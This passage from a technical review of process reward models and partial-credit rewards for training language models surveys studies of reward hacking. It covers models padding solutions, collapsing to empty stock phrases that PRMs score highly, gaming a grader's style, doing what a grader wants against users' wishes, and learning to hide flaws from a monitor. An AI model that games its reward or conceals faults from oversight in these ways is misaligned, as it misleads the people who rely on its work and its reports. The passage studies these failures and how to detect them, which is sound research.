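Two common remedies for long outputs are to charge a fixed amount per step and to adjust the reward for length. Gao and colleagues tested both by padding correct solutions with nonsense or repeated text, and found that either remedy could still score a padded solution above the original. They proposed two others. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and removes anything positive:

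reward for a step = min(PRM score − η, 0)

A good step then earns nothing and a bad one loses reward, so extra steps never help. The second, Delta, uses the difference between neighboring scores:

reward for a step = its PRM score − the next step's PRM score

Each step's reward is its own score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets nothing, since the answer check already covers it. This is the reverse of rewarding a rise in potential, which subtracts the current value from the next one. The rewards from any step before the last through to the end add up to that step's own score, so later steps can't increase the sum, and the total for an attempt equals the score of its first step.

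The next table applies these rules to the PRM scores used earlier for the pens problem: 0.9 for a step that looks right, 0.1 for one that looks wrong and 0.95 for an opening remark. The threshold η is 0.8.

| What the model writes | Sum | Clip | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt B | 2.0 | −1.4 | 0.9 |
| Attempt B, plus eight correct restatements | 9.2 | −1.4 | 0.9 |
| Two opening remarks alone | 1.9 | 0 | 0.95 |

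Padding no longer helps, but under both rules two empty remarks score higher than B's partly correct attempt. Only the final-answer reward encourages the model to attempt the problem, and that reward has no effect when every answer in the group is wrong.

With Clip and Delta together, accuracy on MATH reached 31.4%, less than a percentage point above the final-answer reward alone, so on this model the remedies mostly prevented harm. Standardizing the PRM scores, as *DeepSeekMath* did, only delayed the problem, with accuracy at 29.7% after two passes through the data before it fell to 12.4% after five.

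Repetition can also get past an answer checker. Cheng and colleagues found that a few long, highly repetitive attempts that the checker had marked correct could make training collapse within five updates. Some designers penalize repetition. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a reward that subtracts 0.3 when an attempt loops without reaching the exact answer. The PRM that scores the steps must also detect the loop, so the penalty is only as reliable as that PRM.

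### Training on PRM scores alone

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a PRM's score is the whole reward. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from the 2024 AIME, once with each of two PRMs. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM estimates the chance of success after each step, and its score for the last step was the reward. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM looks for the first error, so the reward was its lowest step score.

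With the Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. The model wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model gave every problem the same response: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

Scoring a response by its lowest-scoring step gives full marks to an empty remark such as "Thank you," which Cheng and colleagues' model learned to write under this rule. Once a model writes the same remark on every attempt, GRPO can't correct it, because identical attempts provide no training signal.

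These runs were close to a worst case. The model was small, trained on very few problems, and could solve almost none of them at the start, so its accuracy had little room to fall and might not have risen much under any reward. A final-answer reward would also have favored writing more than one sentence whenever the model had some chance of success. Few designers would train with a PRM alone throughout, but the result still matters for partial credit because a method such as VeriGate relies on a PRM alone in groups where every attempt fails.

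### Separating style from content

Tiwari and colleagues then asked how much of the higher Skywork score came from wording. They had the trained model solve problems from the 2025 AIME, which it had not trained on, and reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. For example, "Compute the sum of the first three terms" might become "Add the initial three numbers together". If the training had improved only the reasoning, rewording should not have changed the scores.

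| Solutions | Average PRM score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that:

share due to style = (0.641 − 0.472) ÷ (0.641 − 0.246) = 43%

The remaining 57% persisted after the solutions were reworded, but that doesn't show that the reasoning improved. Accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero, and rewording keeps the same steps in the same order, so a reworded solution can still look more thorough than it is.

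Before training, when the team reworded ordinary solutions from *ProcessBench*, the average score fell by only 0.01 with the Qwen PRM and 0.02 with the Skywork PRM. The preference for style appeared only after training had searched for it, so a PRM can pass a test on ordinary solutions and still be easy to game.

However, the comparison is imperfect because the test on ordinary solutions used the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, while the training run used the 1.5-billion-parameter version. The team also didn't reword the solutions from before training. Some of the 0.169 may therefore reflect the smaller PRM's scores changing more with any rewording.

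### Planted errors that the PRMs missed

Tiwari and colleagues also damaged *ProcessBench* solutions or their questions and measured how far PRM scores fell. A score can fall by at most 1, and a reliable PRM's scores should fall a lot.

| Change | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Inserted a false assumption in the reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |
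| Paired the solution with a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Removed the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The Skywork PRM largely missed the false assumptions, which fits with the high scores it gave to elaborate wrong solutions. The Qwen PRM did much better on average, but it lowered some scores by the full amount and left many others almost unchanged. Its scores hardly changed when the question was missing, much like those of the reward models Xu and colleagues tested.

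*Reward Under Attack* is inconsistent about solutions paired with the wrong question. Its text says the Skywork PRM reliably catches them, with a typical drop of about 0.8, while the Qwen PRM mostly misses them. But the averages show small drops for both, with the larger one for the Qwen PRM. The experiment therefore doesn't establish which PRM better detects mismatched solutions. Some of the planted assumptions may also have been harmless. One example assumes that two numbers are greater than 20 and then continues the calculation, which need not make any later step wrong.

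### When the score keeps rising after success has peaked

A PRM can help early in a training run and do harm later. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the household tasks in ALFWorld. The PRM, trained on 10,000 of the model's own attempts, estimated the chance of success after each action. After 400 training steps, the success rate began to fall from 82% and eventually reached 70%, while the PRM's scores on validation tasks kept rising.

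Choudhury names two possible causes of such gaming. The model may drift too far from the attempts the PRM was trained on, or the PRM may have been trained on too few attempts to score new ones well. The experiment controlled for drift to study the second cause. After each round of training, Choudhury collected 10,000 new attempts, retrained the PRM on them, and then trained the model again while keeping it close to its previous version. With this retraining, success on unfamiliar tasks rose from 64.9% to 88.1% over three rounds, mostly in the second.

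DeepSeek had objected to this kind of retraining in January 2025, when *DeepSeek-R1* listed PRMs among the approaches that had not worked. The company gave three reasons. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels are unreliable and human labeling doesn't scale. Third, a PRM leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more compute and complicates the process. DeepSeek still considered PRMs useful for ranking finished solutions. Its objections apply mainly to trained scorers. Checking an intermediate result against a known value avoids retraining a PRM, although a faulty check can still reward wrong work.

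A model can game a reward through habit alone. But in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that later versions from a training run of OpenAI's o3 more often did what they had learned their grader wanted, even when users or developers wanted the opposite. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research and researchers from three other organizations, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make such traits more common.

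### Testing a training run for gaming

A designer can start by plotting raw partial-credit scores and final-answer accuracy separately, on problems outside the training set. Raw scores are necessary because GRPO's advantages average zero within a group whatever the model does. If partial credit climbs while accuracy stalls or falls, as in Choudhury's run, the model is probably gaming the reward. The plot is least useful on problems the model never solves, where accuracy stays at zero whether the model is learning sound opening steps or empty phrases. Adding some easier problems helps, because better steps should produce right answers there first. The plot can also miss gaming that happens while accuracy is still improving.

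The next test is to score the same attempts with a second judge that played no part in training. Agrawal and colleagues did this with a second PRM and found a model whose solutions scored well only with the PRM it had trained on. But two judges can share a weakness. Choudhury trained several reward models on different parts of the data, and all their scores kept rising as the model got worse. A judge that works differently is more likely to give a different score. For example, a judge that estimates the chance of solving a hard problem should give an opening remark a low score even if the remark contains no error.

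The second judge's score is no longer an independent test once it is added to the reward. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that combining several reward models reduces gaming but does not end it. They also describe a method that penalizes a model when a monitor finds flaws in its reasoning, and warn that the model may learn to hide its gaming instead of stopping.

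If the second judge's scores also rise, rewording the solutions can show whether style is responsible. The designer should reword solutions from before and after training and compare the drops in score. Suppose rewording had also lowered the score of the earlier solutions in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment by 0.02. The drop due to training would then be 0.149 instead of 0.169, and style would account for 38% of the gain instead of 43%. Someone should check a sample of the reworded solutions, because the rewriting model may correct a mistake or add one. This test won't detect repetition used as padding, or empty remarks, because both remain after rewording.

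Counts of steps and tokens detect padding and collapsed solutions. Gao and colleagues saw both counts rise as their model filled its solutions with short steps, whereas both fall sharply when solutions collapse to a single sentence. The designer should also record how many attempts give an answer and how many hit the length limit. Token counts are needed as well as step counts because a model can change its step count just by relabeling its work, as happened with the first version of VPPO. A change in length is a reason to look closer but doesn't prove gaming, because harder problems can call for longer reasoning, and methods such as SHAPE shorten attempts while raising accuracy. A model that games the reward through style may change neither count.

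The last test is to read the wrong attempts that earned the most partial credit. Some will be near misses like B, which deserve the credit. Others may be padded, empty or unfinished, and these show most directly which weakness the model is exploiting. Samples should come from many points in the run, because Cheng and colleagues' training collapsed quickly.

Readers can be fooled too. Liu and colleagues cite research in which training on human preferences made models better at persuading people to accept wrong answers. A reader should therefore have the correct solution at hand and mark the first error before seeing the PRM's score. A small sample can miss a trick the model uses only occasionally, and reading only failures will miss attempts like C, whose errors cancel out.

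## Withholding credit from right answers reached by flawed reasoning

Flawed positives, the attempts that reach the right answer through at least one invalid step, make up a large share of what a final-answer reward reinforces. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of the attempts with right answers when three open models solved problems from DAPO-Math. When they trained one of the models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a final-answer reward, its accuracy rose steadily but the flawed share stayed at about 30%. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, judged the reasoning. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Claude judge 2,000 attempts by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it found flaws in 26% of those with right answers.

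One of Ding and colleagues' examples comes from the 2024 AIME. Alice chooses a set of positive integers, and Bob lists every finite set of positive integers whose largest member is one of hers. Bob's list has 2,024 sets, and the problem asks for the sum of Alice's numbers. The model used a wrong formula to count Bob's sets, found no set of numbers that fit, settled on the numbers 1 to 10 anyway and added them to get 55. The correct numbers are 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11, which also sum to 55.

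The percentages depend on the judge and on what it counts as a flaw. Ye and colleagues told Claude to count guesses and skipped steps as well as errors. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, had a language model judge each step separately in about 1,000 attempts by an 8-billion-parameter model. The judge found a wrong step in half of the attempts with right answers (194 of 388). Judging every step gives an unreliable judge more chances to wrongly reject one. These attempts averaged five steps, so a judge that wrongly rejects one sound step in 20 would flag 23% of fully sound attempts.

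### Why reaching answers and reasoning soundly are separate aims

A model that always solves the pens problem like attempt C earns the same final-answer reward as one that always solves it like attempt A. Potential-based shaping keeps the two equal, and so does progressive point matching if it gives full credit for reaching the answer. These methods can help a model find right answers sooner, but discouraging C requires changing the objective so that C earns less in total than A.

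In *The Policy Cliff*, a mathematical analysis of how rewards determine policies, Xu (2025) proves that when two choices tie, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make either one strictly better. A small change can therefore break the tie between A and C, but it can just as easily break it in the wrong direction. For example, a judge with a slight bias toward short solutions could tip a model toward skipping steps.

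Under GRPO, the effect of a small penalty depends on the group, as does the effect of a small weight on step scores. A penalty of 0.01 lowers C's advantage in the pens group only from +1 to +0.99. In a group of three sound attempts and one flawed one, the same penalty gives the flawed attempt an advantage of −1.73.

A final-answer reward does still encourage sound reasoning indirectly, because flawed reasoning fails more often. Ye and colleagues express this with a formula in which p is the chance that the model reasons validly and ε is the chance that flawed reasoning reaches the right answer anyway. If valid reasoning always succeeds, then

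expected reward = p + ε × (1 − p)

Raising p by 10 percentage points raises the expected reward by 9.5 points when ε is 0.05, but by only 2 points when ε is 0.8. Random guessing on four-option multiple-choice questions already gives an ε of 0.25, which weakens the incentive.

### Training a detector of flawed positives

Ding and colleagues' flawed-aware policy optimization (FAPO) takes credit away from right answers when a detector marks the reasoning as flawed. The detector has to read every attempt with a right answer during training, so it must be fast as well as accurate. Ding and colleagues tested candidate detectors on the right-answer solutions in *ProcessBench*. In the table, precision is the share of flagged solutions that are flawed, and recall is the share of flawed solutions that the detector flags.

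| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 69.4% | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7 billion parameters | 76.6% | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72 billion parameters | 74.3% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.1% | 90.8% |
| FAPO's detector, 4 billion parameters | 87.5% | 91.4% |

Qwen3-4B-Instruct caught nearly every flawed solution but also marked many sound ones as flawed, often for trivial reasons such as an unsimplified fraction. Qwen3-32B was more accurate but too slow to use in training, so Ding and colleagues used it to teach the smaller model. They collected solutions with correct answers from Llama and Qwen models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, then ran Qwen3-32B three times on each one to find the first error. They kept a solution only if all three runs agreed, which left about 85,000.

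They then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct by reinforcement learning to write a critique and name the first wrong step. It earns 1 for correctly classifying a solution as sound or flawed and −1 for a wrong classification. When it correctly reports a flaw, it also loses

distance between the named step and the true first error ÷ number of steps

In attempt C, the first error is in the second of four steps. A detector scores 1 for identifying that step, 0.5 for identifying the fourth step instead, and −1 for classifying the attempt as sound. The half-point deduction for choosing the wrong step discourages flawed positives from the detector itself. Without it, a model that guessed "flawed" without finding the error would earn full marks about as often as the guess was right.

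### The penalty and its switch point

With the detector in place, FAPO gives an attempt one of three rewards:

reward = 1, if the answer is right and the reasoning sound

reward = 1 − λ, if the answer is right but the reasoning flawed

reward = −1, if the answer is wrong

GRPO then computes advantages as usual. To see when a flawed positive stops gaining, let α be the share of sound attempts in the group and β the share of wrong ones, so that 1 − α − β are flawed positives. The mean reward is

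mean = α + (1 − λ)(1 − α − β) − β

A flawed positive has an advantage of zero when its own reward, 1 − λ, equals this mean. Solving for the ratio of sound to wrong attempts gives

α ÷ β = 2 ÷ λ − 1

Training reinforces flawed positives below this ratio and discourages them above it, regardless of how many the group contains. Ding and colleagues wanted the switch to happen once sound attempts outnumber wrong ones, so they set λ to 1, which gives a flawed positive a reward of 0. The advantages in three groups of four are then as follows.

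| Group | Sound | Flawed positive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts A, B, C and D | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| Three sound, one flawed | +0.58 | −1.73 | |
| Two flawed, two wrong | | +1 | −1 |

In the pens group, wrong attempts outnumber sound ones by two to one, so C still gets a positive advantage, but a much smaller one than the +1 it gets from a final-answer reward. When the other three attempts are sound, the flawed one gets a large negative advantage. In the last group, no attempt is sound, and the advantages match those of ordinary GRPO. FAPO therefore does not discourage flawed reasoning on problems that the model never solves soundly.

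The switch also happens separately in each group, so at the same point in training, a model can be learning from flawed positives on hard problems and unlearning them on easy ones.

Ding and colleagues argue that FAPO makes updates gentler once sound attempts outnumber wrong ones by more than three to one, because the rewards then have a larger standard deviation than under GRPO. But they overlook that FAPO also lowers the mean reward, which increases a sound attempt's advantage. With six sound attempts, one flawed positive and one wrong attempt, a sound attempt's advantage rises from +0.38 under GRPO to +0.54 under FAPO. It rises for every mix that includes a flawed positive, so the formula can't explain the smoother training curves they report.

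### Why flawed positives can help early in training

Early in training, a model may have few sound solutions to learn from. A solution that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning usually contains some correct work, and it gives its group a right answer to compare with the wrong ones. If such solutions counted as wrong, many groups that now contain both right and wrong answers would become all wrong.

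Ding and colleagues found that flawed positives were most common on problems the model seldom solved. In an early trial, they gave flawed positives the same reward as wrong answers. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME ended up clearly higher than with the final-answer reward, but the improvement took longer to appear.

Their test of different penalties gives less support for leniency. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model with four values of λ. Two values in their table don't match their formula, so the values below come from the formula.

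| λ | Reward for a flawed positive | Ratio of sound to wrong attempts at the switch | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (final answers only) | 1 | no switch | 32.1 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2 | 34.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 36.8 |
| 4/3 | −1/3 | 1/2 | 39.6 |

The score rose with every increase in the penalty. At λ = 4/3, C's advantage in the pens group is zero. The table includes only values below λ = 2, which would treat flawed positives as wrong answers from the start, so it doesn't show whether early leniency helps.

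### What FAPO changed

In the main comparison, a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 54.8% over six tests of mathematics, code and science when trained with FAPO, and 51.0% when trained with a final-answer reward. FAPO led to higher scores on all six tests, including a gain of 5.0 points on code, although the model had trained only on mathematics. Running the detector lengthened training by less than 20%. When Ding and colleagues used the untrained Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the detector instead, the results were worse, so some of the benefit depends on the detector's accuracy.

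The share of right answers reached by flawed reasoning was measured in two ways, once with Qwen3-32B and once by reading 20 right answers from each model on each test.

| Test | Qwen3-32B, final answers only | Qwen3-32B, FAPO | Human readers, final answers only | Human readers, FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.5% | 7.1% | 4 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| AIME 2025 | 10.9% | 1.7% | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
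| GPQA-Diamond | 45.7% | 42.0% | 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

Both measures favor FAPO, but Qwen3-32B had also labeled the detector's training data, so a model trained with that detector may have learned to produce reasoning that Qwen3-32B accepts. The human readings avoid this problem, but they found flaws in 15 of 60 solutions for one model and 9 of 60 for the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The much higher figures on GPQA-Diamond fit the earlier point about guessing, since it is a multiple-choice science test.

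FAPO uses its detector only to reduce the reward for right answers reached by flawed reasoning. Ding and colleagues also tried to improve the reasoning by rewarding the share of steps before the first detected error. The model began to leave out steps it was not very confident about, which produced more unexplained jumps, and its early gains stalled.

### Filtering attempts instead of penalizing them

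Ye and colleagues keep the final-answer reward but change which attempts the model learns from. Their method, PROF, generates eight attempts per problem and uses four for the update, two right and two wrong if possible. Among right answers, it keeps the attempts with the highest average PRM step scores. Among wrong answers, the PROF-BOTH version keeps those with the lowest average scores, while the PROF-POS version chooses at random. Attempts with only one step or with 30 or more receive a large deduction, which stops the model from gaining by merging or splitting its steps too far.

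If PROF-BOTH kept one right and one wrong attempt at the pens problem, it would probably keep A and D. Training would then reinforce A and discourage D, while C and B would have no effect. PROF would therefore neither reward nor penalize C, and the same is true of B's correct opening steps.

Ye and colleagues report that the filter removed 66% of the flawed positives among their 2,000 attempts. But it removed half of all the attempts with right answers, so choosing at random would have removed about 50% of the flawed ones. The flawed share of the remaining right answers fell from 26% to 18%, and about two-thirds of the discarded right answers were sound. PROF also keeps every right answer when only one or two of the eight attempts are right, which is where flawed positives are likely to be most common.

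The next table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests. Blend adds the average PRM score to the final-answer reward.

| Starting model | GRPO | Blend | PROF-POS | PROF-BOTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Filtering was safer than Blend, which adds the PRM's scores to the reward. With Blend, the 7-billion-parameter model raised its average score by writing longer and more repetitive attempts. PROF-POS beat GRPO on all three models. PROF-BOTH trailed GRPO on the Llama model, perhaps because the PRM was trained on Qwen solutions and scored Llama's less accurately. GRPO generated four attempts per problem in these runs and PROF generated eight, but Ye and colleagues report that PROF still led by almost two points at equal compute.

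A filter can also push a model toward whatever the PRM scores highly, since training reinforces only the right answers with the highest PRM scores. Ye and colleagues gave the PRM more influence by generating more attempts per problem while still keeping four, and accuracy first rose and then fell. They suggest that reward hacking caused the decline. It came later with PROF-POS, which relies less on the PRM.

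After training, Claude found flawed reasoning in 8% of GRPO's right answers on the test problems and 6% of PROF's. If these figures are comparable with the original 26%, most of the fall happened without any filtering. This seems to conflict with Ding and colleagues' run, in which the flawed share stayed at about 30% under a final-answer reward, but their figure comes from a different judge and from attempts at the training problems. The choice of problems could matter a great deal, because a model is less likely to reach a right answer by luck when the problems are easier.

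### Checking steps against a rubric

FAPO and PROF treat a flawed positive as a single unit, so C loses credit for its correct first step as well as for its errors. Xie and colleagues' method, SRaR, credits each step separately using a rubric, a short checklist written for each problem. To write the rubrics, GPT-5 solved each training problem several times, compared its right and wrong solutions, and listed the steps a good solution should contain, the mistakes to avoid and any especially good ideas. During training, another language model identifies which rubric items apply to an attempt and which step each item belongs to.

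A required step or a good idea earns credit and a listed mistake loses it. SRaR adds up the credit at each step, then standardizes the total against the same-numbered step in the group's other attempts:

advantage of a step = advantage from the final answer + standardized rubric score of the step

Suppose the rubric for the pens problem requires "subtracts 6 from 96 to get 90", and the judge checks this at the second step of all four attempts. A and B pass and get +1, while C and D fail and get −1. Adding these values to the final-answer advantages gives a total of +2 for A's second step, −2 for D's, and 0 for B's and C's. The update no longer reinforces C's wrong subtraction or discourages B's correct one.

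Xie and colleagues then compared SRaR with Rubrics as Rewards by examining single attempts at each of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME. Rubrics as Rewards is an earlier method that combines the checklist into one score for the whole attempt.

| Model | Right answers | Right answers containing a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 4 | 0 |
| Rubrics as Rewards | 12 | 2 |
| SRaR | 14 | 0 |

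Finding no flaws in 14 right answers is encouraging but weak evidence. If SRaR's true rate of flaws were one in six, the same as the earlier method's, there would be an 8% chance of finding none in 14. The comparison also leaves out models trained only on final answers, so it doesn't show how much sounder SRaR's reasoning is than theirs.

The evidence on accuracy is stronger. On six mathematics tests, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 72.5% with SRaR, 69.0% with Rubrics as Rewards and 67.3% with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that rewards final answers and was run with the same training settings as SRaR. The model kept restarting or rechecking its work in 26.5% of attempts with SRaR, compared with 48.1% with the earlier method.

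Xie and colleagues claim that standardizing the two parts of the reward separately stops a model from inflating its advantage by gaming the rubric. Separate standardization limits this inflation, but a step that fools the judge still gets a higher advantage. In their test, merging the two parts into one reward lowered average accuracy by only 0.5 points, so separating them seems to matter less than giving credit to individual steps.

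### Grading proofs and checking the grader

A proof has no final answer to check, so a designer must reward the reasoning itself. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek trained a language model to grade whole proofs. A complete and rigorous proof earns 1, a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or missing details earns 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof earns 0. By that standard, B might earn 0.5 despite its one arithmetic slip and C would earn 0, whereas a final-answer reward would rank C above B.

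The grader learned from proofs that mathematicians had scored, and its reward depended on how close its score came to theirs. Much as in final-answer training, the grader could get this reward with flawed reasoning, by giving a bad proof the right score while reporting faults that the proof didn't contain. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported faults were real and justified the score, and they multiplied the grader's reward by the result. The average quality of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate as before. The second model supplied those quality ratings, so they aren't independent evidence.

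The model that writes the proofs must also grade its own work. Its reward, provided that it follows the required format, is

reward = 0.76 × grade of the proof + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

The quality of the self-assessment depends on both how close its score is to the grader's and whether the faults it reports are real. A model that writes a worthless proof and admits it can earn 0.24, while one that calls the same proof perfect earns nothing. A correct proof earns at least 0.76 whatever the model writes about it, so a model never earns more by admitting a failure than by writing a correct proof. Before this training, the model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the grader easily found errors in them.

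As the model improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so Shao and colleagues kept retraining the grader on new proofs. They had it examine each proof many times and accepted a low score only if enough of the analyses supporting it passed the second check. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labels entirely.

The finished model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition on which the best human score was 90. Human experts graded its proofs. The model started with 64 candidate proofs per problem, checked each 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. The results show that a model trained with a graded reward can write very strong proofs. They don't show how much the graded reward contributed, because Shao and colleagues didn't train a comparable model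 with another reward.

### When the detector is wrong

The main practical objection to penalizing flawed positives is that detectors also reject sound work. About one in eight of the solutions that FAPO's detector flagged on the benchmark was sound. These mistakes do the most harm on problems the model has mastered. If eight attempts at a problem are all correct and sound, a final-answer reward produces no update. If the detector wrongly flags one of them, FAPO gives that attempt an advantage of −2.65.

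As training makes flawed reasoning rarer, a growing share of the penalties also falls on sound reasoning. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the right answers reached by flawed reasoning and wrongly flags 5% of those reached by sound reasoning. When 30% of right answers have flawed reasoning, about 89% of its flags are correct. When only 5% do, about 49% are correct. A detector's precision therefore needs checking again late in training, on attempts from the model at that stage.

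Detectors that attribute errors to specific steps can also pick the wrong step. Two members of Xie and colleagues' team reviewed 664 rubric decisions and agreed with the judge on 89.3% of them. When the reviewers and the judge both identified a step, they picked the same one 80.7% of the time. SRaR still outperformed Rubrics as Rewards when the judge was replaced with either of two others, one of them much smaller, but its lead shrank from 3.6 points to about 2.

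It is also hard to decide how to treat mistakes that a model later corrects. If a model writes 96 − 6 = 88, notices the error and changes it to 90, its attempt still contains an invalid step, so by the strict definition it is a flawed positive. Ding and colleagues accept this to some extent. They consider long self-correction useful early in training but undesirable once the model can solve a problem directly, and attempts did become shorter under FAPO. *DeepSeekMath-V2* instead rewards a model for finding its own errors. If a problem is hard enough to need several tries, a designer should probably tell the detector to ignore mistakes that the model has already fixed.

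Hu, Ward and colleagues warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (2026) that penalizing the faults a monitor detects can teach a model to commit faults the monitor misses. This problem is less likely to affect Ye and colleagues' figures than FAPO's, because Claude measured the flawed share but played no part in the filtering.

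## Measured effects on accuracy and variance

Papers on partial credit often report that it makes training more stable or lowers its variance. Those words can refer to four different quantities, and a change in one doesn't imply a change in the others.

| Quantity | What varies | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the gradient (the computed update) | The update that each attempt would produce | Training needs fewer attempts to find the right direction |
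| Spread of rewards within a group | The rewards of attempts at one problem | The group may have little to teach, and nothing if the spread is zero |
| Differences between training runs | The final accuracy of runs that differ only in their random choices | One run is a good guide to the next |
| Noise in the test score | A finished model's score on other problems or repeated attempts | A small gap between two models is more likely to be real |

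In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu and colleagues derived how gradient noise changes with problem length, then tested the prediction using success rates. Agrawal and colleagues counted groups whose final-answer rewards were all the same. Xie and colleagues proved that their method gives each step's rubric scores the same spread as the final-answer advantages. This keeps one part of the reward from dominating the other, but the proof doesn't show that two training runs would produce similar results.

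In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed. The models answered 66.0%, 65.2% and 62.7% of the GSM8K test problems correctly, a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points. For the first run, resampling the 1,319 test problems gave a 95% interval of 63.5% to 68.6%. That interval accounts for variation from the choice of test problems but not for variation between training runs, so a comparison of two single runs is less certain than such intervals suggest.

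### A graded reward that was steadier but less accurate

Sahoo (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, compared a nearly all-or-nothing reward, a graded reward and two mixtures of them. Sahoo used GRPO to train a small set of added weights in Qwen3-4B, with 1,000 GSM8K problems, 200 training steps and four attempts per problem. The "hard" reward gives 1 for an exactly correct answer and a small bonus for the required format, with the total capped at 1. The "continuous" reward is a weighted sum of four scores: how close the final number is to the correct answer, how much probability the model assigns to its own text, how much the text looks like reasoning (its length, step words and mathematical symbols), and whether the reasoning agrees with the stated answer.

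The two hybrids move gradually from one reward to the other between steps 50 and 150. Sahoo measured stability as

stability = 1 ÷ (1 + variance of the rewards logged during training)

| Reward | Correct answers out of 100 | Stability | Variance implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 40 | 0.862 | 0.16 |
| Continuous | 28 | 0.911 | 0.10 |
| Continuous, then hard | 33 | 0.755 | 0.32 |
| Hard, then continuous | 33 | 0.904 | 0.11 |

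The hard reward produced the most accurate model, but the continuous reward had the highest stability score and one hybrid had the lowest. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that the hybrids are more stable than either reward alone. The convergence figures also give little support to its claim that the hybrids converge faster, since all four runs reached their maximum training accuracy by the fourth or fifth step of 200.

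The stability score is closest to the spread of rewards within a group, but it pools rewards from different problems and stages of training. It is a poor measure of whether training is stable. Dividing every hard reward by 10 would raise the score from 0.862 to 0.998 without changing the advantages GRPO computes. A constant reward would score a perfect 1, even though the model would learn nothing from it. The score of 0.755 reported for one hybrid also can't be right as described, because rewards between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, so the score can't fall below 0.8.

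The accuracy results are suggestive at best. Each reward had one training run, and the 12-point gap between the hard and continuous rewards is about 1.8 times its standard error on 100 problems. All four scores are also low. Ahmadi and colleagues measured 63.4% on GSM8K for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without additional training, so the output format or another part of Sahoo's set-up may have lowered all four scores.

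In the final measurements, the model trained on the continuous reward assigned a lower probability to its own text than the model trained on the hard reward assigned to its text. This doesn't support Sahoo's suggestion that the continuous-reward model learned to make its text more probable instead of making its answers correct.

The experiment is also a weak test of partial credit, because none of the four scores checks an intermediate result. One part of the closeness score compares only the size of the two numbers:

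1 ÷ (1 + |log₁₀|answer| − log₁₀|correct answer||)

In the pens problem, the correct profit is $80. On this part of the closeness score, B's answer of $90 earns 0.951 and D's answer of −$72 earns 0.956, because the formula ignores the minus sign. D scores slightly higher even though it misread the problem and B made only a single slip. Another part of the closeness score favors B.

### A reward for writing at least three lines

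In their main experiment, Ahmadi and colleagues searched for better reward functions. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on GSM8K with three fixed rewards for the format and the final answer. Kimi K2, another language model, then wrote 50 additional reward functions over five rounds, with the rankings from earlier rounds in its prompt. The team added each one to the fixed rewards, trained the model for 500 steps and ranked the results by performance on the test problems.

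The top-ranked function counts the nonblank lines in the model's reasoning. It gives 3 points for three or more lines, 2 for two, 1 for one and −1 for leaving out the reasoning section. It doesn't check what the lines contain, so all four attempts at the pens problem would earn 3 points if they put each calculation on its own line. Adding this function raised accuracy from 43.8% to 64.9%. The second-ranked function, which did almost as well, checks only whether the reasoning contains any arithmetic.

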